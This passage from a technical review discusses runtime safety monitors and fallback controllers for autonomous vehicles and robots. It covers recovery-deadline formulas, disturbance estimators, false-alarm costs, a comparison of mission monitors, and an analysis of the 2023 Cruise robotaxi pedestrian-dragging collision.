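| 0.25 s | 1.69 m | 2.31 m | 1.96 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

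The equations in the proof leave out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. With a 0.50 s horizon, each controller was safe alone, but the combination broke the 1 m limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when the system switched directly to the faster controller during a recovery. Only the 0.75 s horizon was safe in every setting. Jäger and colleagues found this margin by testing, so it is not proven safe for other surfaces or faults. They suggest including the missing effects in the verification before deployment.

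The system also supervised a neural network trained to imitate a human operator. With a horizon of 0.6 s, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path in three runs on an urban track. Interventions were brief and averaged one per run.

### Recovery with a deadline

A verified controller that will eventually return the system to normal may still take too long if the system's battery is low or another vehicle is approaching. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) therefore design backup controllers that must bring the system from anywhere in their recovery region to a smaller preferred region by a deadline, while staying in the safe set.

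They measure the system's deviation from its target with a quadratic function V, which works like stored energy. To meet a deadline of k control steps, V must shrink at each step by at least the fraction

α = 1 − (r/R)^(2/k)

where r is the distance from the target to the nearest edge of the preferred region and R the distance to the farthest edge of the safe set. If r is half of R and the controller runs 50 times a second, V must shrink by 2.7 per cent per step for a one-second deadline and by 1.1 per cent for 2.5 seconds.

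Shorter recovery deadlines are harder to meet. For a simulated aircraft, Adhikary and Dey found backup controllers that met a one-second deadline at five sampling rates, and a 2.5-second deadline at nine. For an inverted pendulum, they found three for a two-second deadline and eight for 2.5 seconds. With a one-second deadline, the pendulum's controllers could recover only from regions too small to be useful. Requiring faster recovery can therefore mean that the normal controller must keep the system closer to its target before any alarm.

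The formula for α treats a reduction in V as an equal reduction in squared distance, but the two can differ if the region where V is below a given value is elongated. If that region is three times as long as it is wide, the state can be up to three times as far from the target at the deadline as the formula implies, so a strict guarantee would require faster decay. The controllers also rely on linearised models, and all the evidence comes from simulation.

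### A wider set with a disturbance estimate

A backup controller that always guards against the worst disturbance is often too cautious. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces this caution by estimating the current disturbance. The method resembles the robust adaptive backup filter described earlier, but it handles disturbances that vary over time instead of constant unknown parameters.

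The filter's safety margin covers the error in the estimate, which after t seconds is at most

δ·e^(−λt) + (ν/λ)·(1 − e^(−λt))

Here δ limits the size of the disturbance, ν limits how fast it can change, and λ is the estimator's gain. With δ = 0.08 and ν = 0.016, as in one of the simulations, and a gain of 1, the error bound falls to 0.019 after three seconds. It never falls below 0.016, because the disturbance keeps changing while the estimator follows it.

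In that simulation, the primary controller drove a point mass towards a forbidden region. A filter that ignored the disturbance let the mass enter. A filter designed for the worst disturbance and the new filter both kept it out, but the new one allowed higher speeds. In a second simulation, a drone lost contact with its operator, and the filter kept it above its minimum altitude by levelling it and applying thrust.

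The proof requires known values of δ and ν, exact knowledge of the state, and a backup set that is invariant under every disturbance up to δ. An alarm may mean that one of these assumptions no longer holds. A sudden loss of grip, for example, acts like a jump in the disturbance, which exceeds any limit on its rate of change. Designers therefore have to choose δ and ν for the faults they want the system to survive, not for normal operation.

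### Learning a new model or calling a person

The system must finish learning a new model before the fallback has to start. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, 60 m from an obstacle, when the monitor raises an alarm. Since θ could be as low as 2, the vehicle must allow 33.3 m to stop, so it can hold its speed for 2.7 s. Within that time it has to collect data, compute a new controller and check it.

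If the road is wet and θ is 4, one step of full braking may remove 0.40 m/s, which shows that θ is at least 3.5. The guaranteed stopping distance from 10 m/s then falls to 16.7 m, and the vehicle can continue with a smaller margin. On ice, the same test would leave the lower limit on θ at 2, so it would not help. The calculation assumes that the braking strength changed and the disturbance bound still holds. If a steep hill caused the alarm, the new estimate of θ could be wrong as soon as the gradient changes.

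A person can recognise causes that the designers never modelled, but usually not before the vehicle has to act. If a driver takes five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 50 m in that time. It is safer to start the fallback at once and let the person decide what happens afterwards.

### Returning to normal operation

If the system switches to the fallback and back at the same boundary, small fluctuations can make it alternate rapidly between the two controllers. Designers prevent this with hysteresis, making the condition for returning to the original controller stricter than the condition for staying with it. Jäger and colleagues let the unverified controller resume only when V is below a chosen fraction of its limit. In their simulations, fractions from 0.8 to 1 made no systematic difference, probably because the recovery regions were large.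 Adhikary and Dey require the state to be back in the preferred region and each controller to run for at least two control steps.

These rules check that the state has recovered, which is enough if the only fault was a bad decision by the unverified controller. After a model is refuted, the normal controller also needs a valid model. A vehicle standing still on ice is in every invariant set, but its controller would repeat the mistake if it set off still assuming that θ is between 6 and 9.

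The vehicle therefore needs positive evidence before it returns to the narrow range. A drop of at least 0.65 m/s in one step of full braking would show that θ is at least 6 again. Designers also need a reason to believe that the ice is behind the vehicle, because the braking test covers only the stretch of road where it took place.

Each time a statistical monitor is restarted, it has another chance of raising a false alarm. If the probability of a false alarm is limited to 5 per cent per restart, the total probability over ten restarts could reach 50 per cent. If the first limit is 2.5 per cent and each restart halves it, the total stays below 5 per cent.

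### When a false alarm does harm

A false alarm costs little if the fallback is harmless, but many fallbacks carry risks. Let c be the probability of a crash if the vehicle continues with a wrong model, f the probability of a crash caused by the fallback, and p the probability that the alarm is genuine. If continuing with a correct model is safe, the fallback is the better choice when

p > f/c

Suppose ice is present at one stop in 10,000, and the monitor always detects it but raises a false alarm at one stop in 1,000. Then only about 9 per cent of alarms are genuine. If c is 10 per cent and f, the chance that hard braking causes a crash, is 0.1 per cent, braking is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1 per cent. With a lorry close behind, f might be 5 per cent, and braking would be worthwhile only if p exceeded 50 per cent.

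*Equipment Recall Report* (Cruise, 2024) describes how General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary recalled software in 1,194 vehicles because it could make them brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached quickly from behind. One cause was that the software responded mistakenly to a perceived risk ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related. It disagreed with the US road safety regulator's conclusion but filed the recall to close the investigation.

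Fallbacks can also interfere with the task without preventing the fault that matters. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, simulated cars whose route planners issued faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. The fallback slowed the car and kept it in its lane. They ran each monitor 108 times:

| Monitor | Average fallbacks per run | Missions completed |
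|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Simplex, checks driving safety | 1.4 | 44% |
| Predicts driving safety | 2.8 | 48% |
| Predicts driving safety and mission progress | 5.4 | 73% |
| Checks current mission status | 30.3 | 44% |
| Collision-avoidance method | 49.6 | 40% |

The completion rates are uncertain by 8 to 9 percentage points. The monitor with the best result intervened moderately often and before the mission became impossible. The monitor that checked only the current mission status intervened more than five times as often, usually too late to help. The comparison favours the mission monitors, because the injected faults did not necessarily make the driving itself unsafe, and the table does not measure how many collisions each monitor prevented.

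### The Cruise collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise (2024) published an outside investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which focused on the company's dealings with regulators and left safety engineering out of its scope. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from that report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

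| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The robotaxi stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | The software detects wheel slip and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest |

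Braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the collision. The vehicle dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h as it pulled over.

The pullover was a fallback meant to reduce risk by moving the car out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved in the collision, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. It classified this collision as a side impact and chose to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the system had wrongly estimated the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position.

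Of the five premises, the state estimate failed. The brakes and steering worked, and Exponent found no hardware or software failure. But the car selected its fallback using the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. The car's body blocked much of the laser sensors' view of her near the bumper. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the collision.

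The car had already stopped when it began the pullover. It could stay there without knowing where the pedestrian was, but moving was safe only if nobody was under the car or in its way. Stopping in traffic has drawbacks too, and Cruise's robotaxis had already caused tension with the city by obstructing emergency crews. Koopman argues that because the car had recently hit a pedestrian and its software could no longer locate her, it should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving.

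The remote staff had no chance to approve or refuse the pullover, because the car moved again a twentieth of a second after stopping. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

A mismatch between expected and actual motion eventually ended the pullover. The pedestrian trapped under the car impeded its movement, and at 3.8 s the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 32 km/h, far faster than the car was moving. The software entered a degraded mode two seconds later and took another three seconds to stop the car. Without this response, the pullover might have continued for up to 30 m. The software did not need to identify the cause of the wheel slip to stop the car, and it still had not detected that a person was underneath.

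Cruise estimated that this fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that the updated version would have kept the car stationary.
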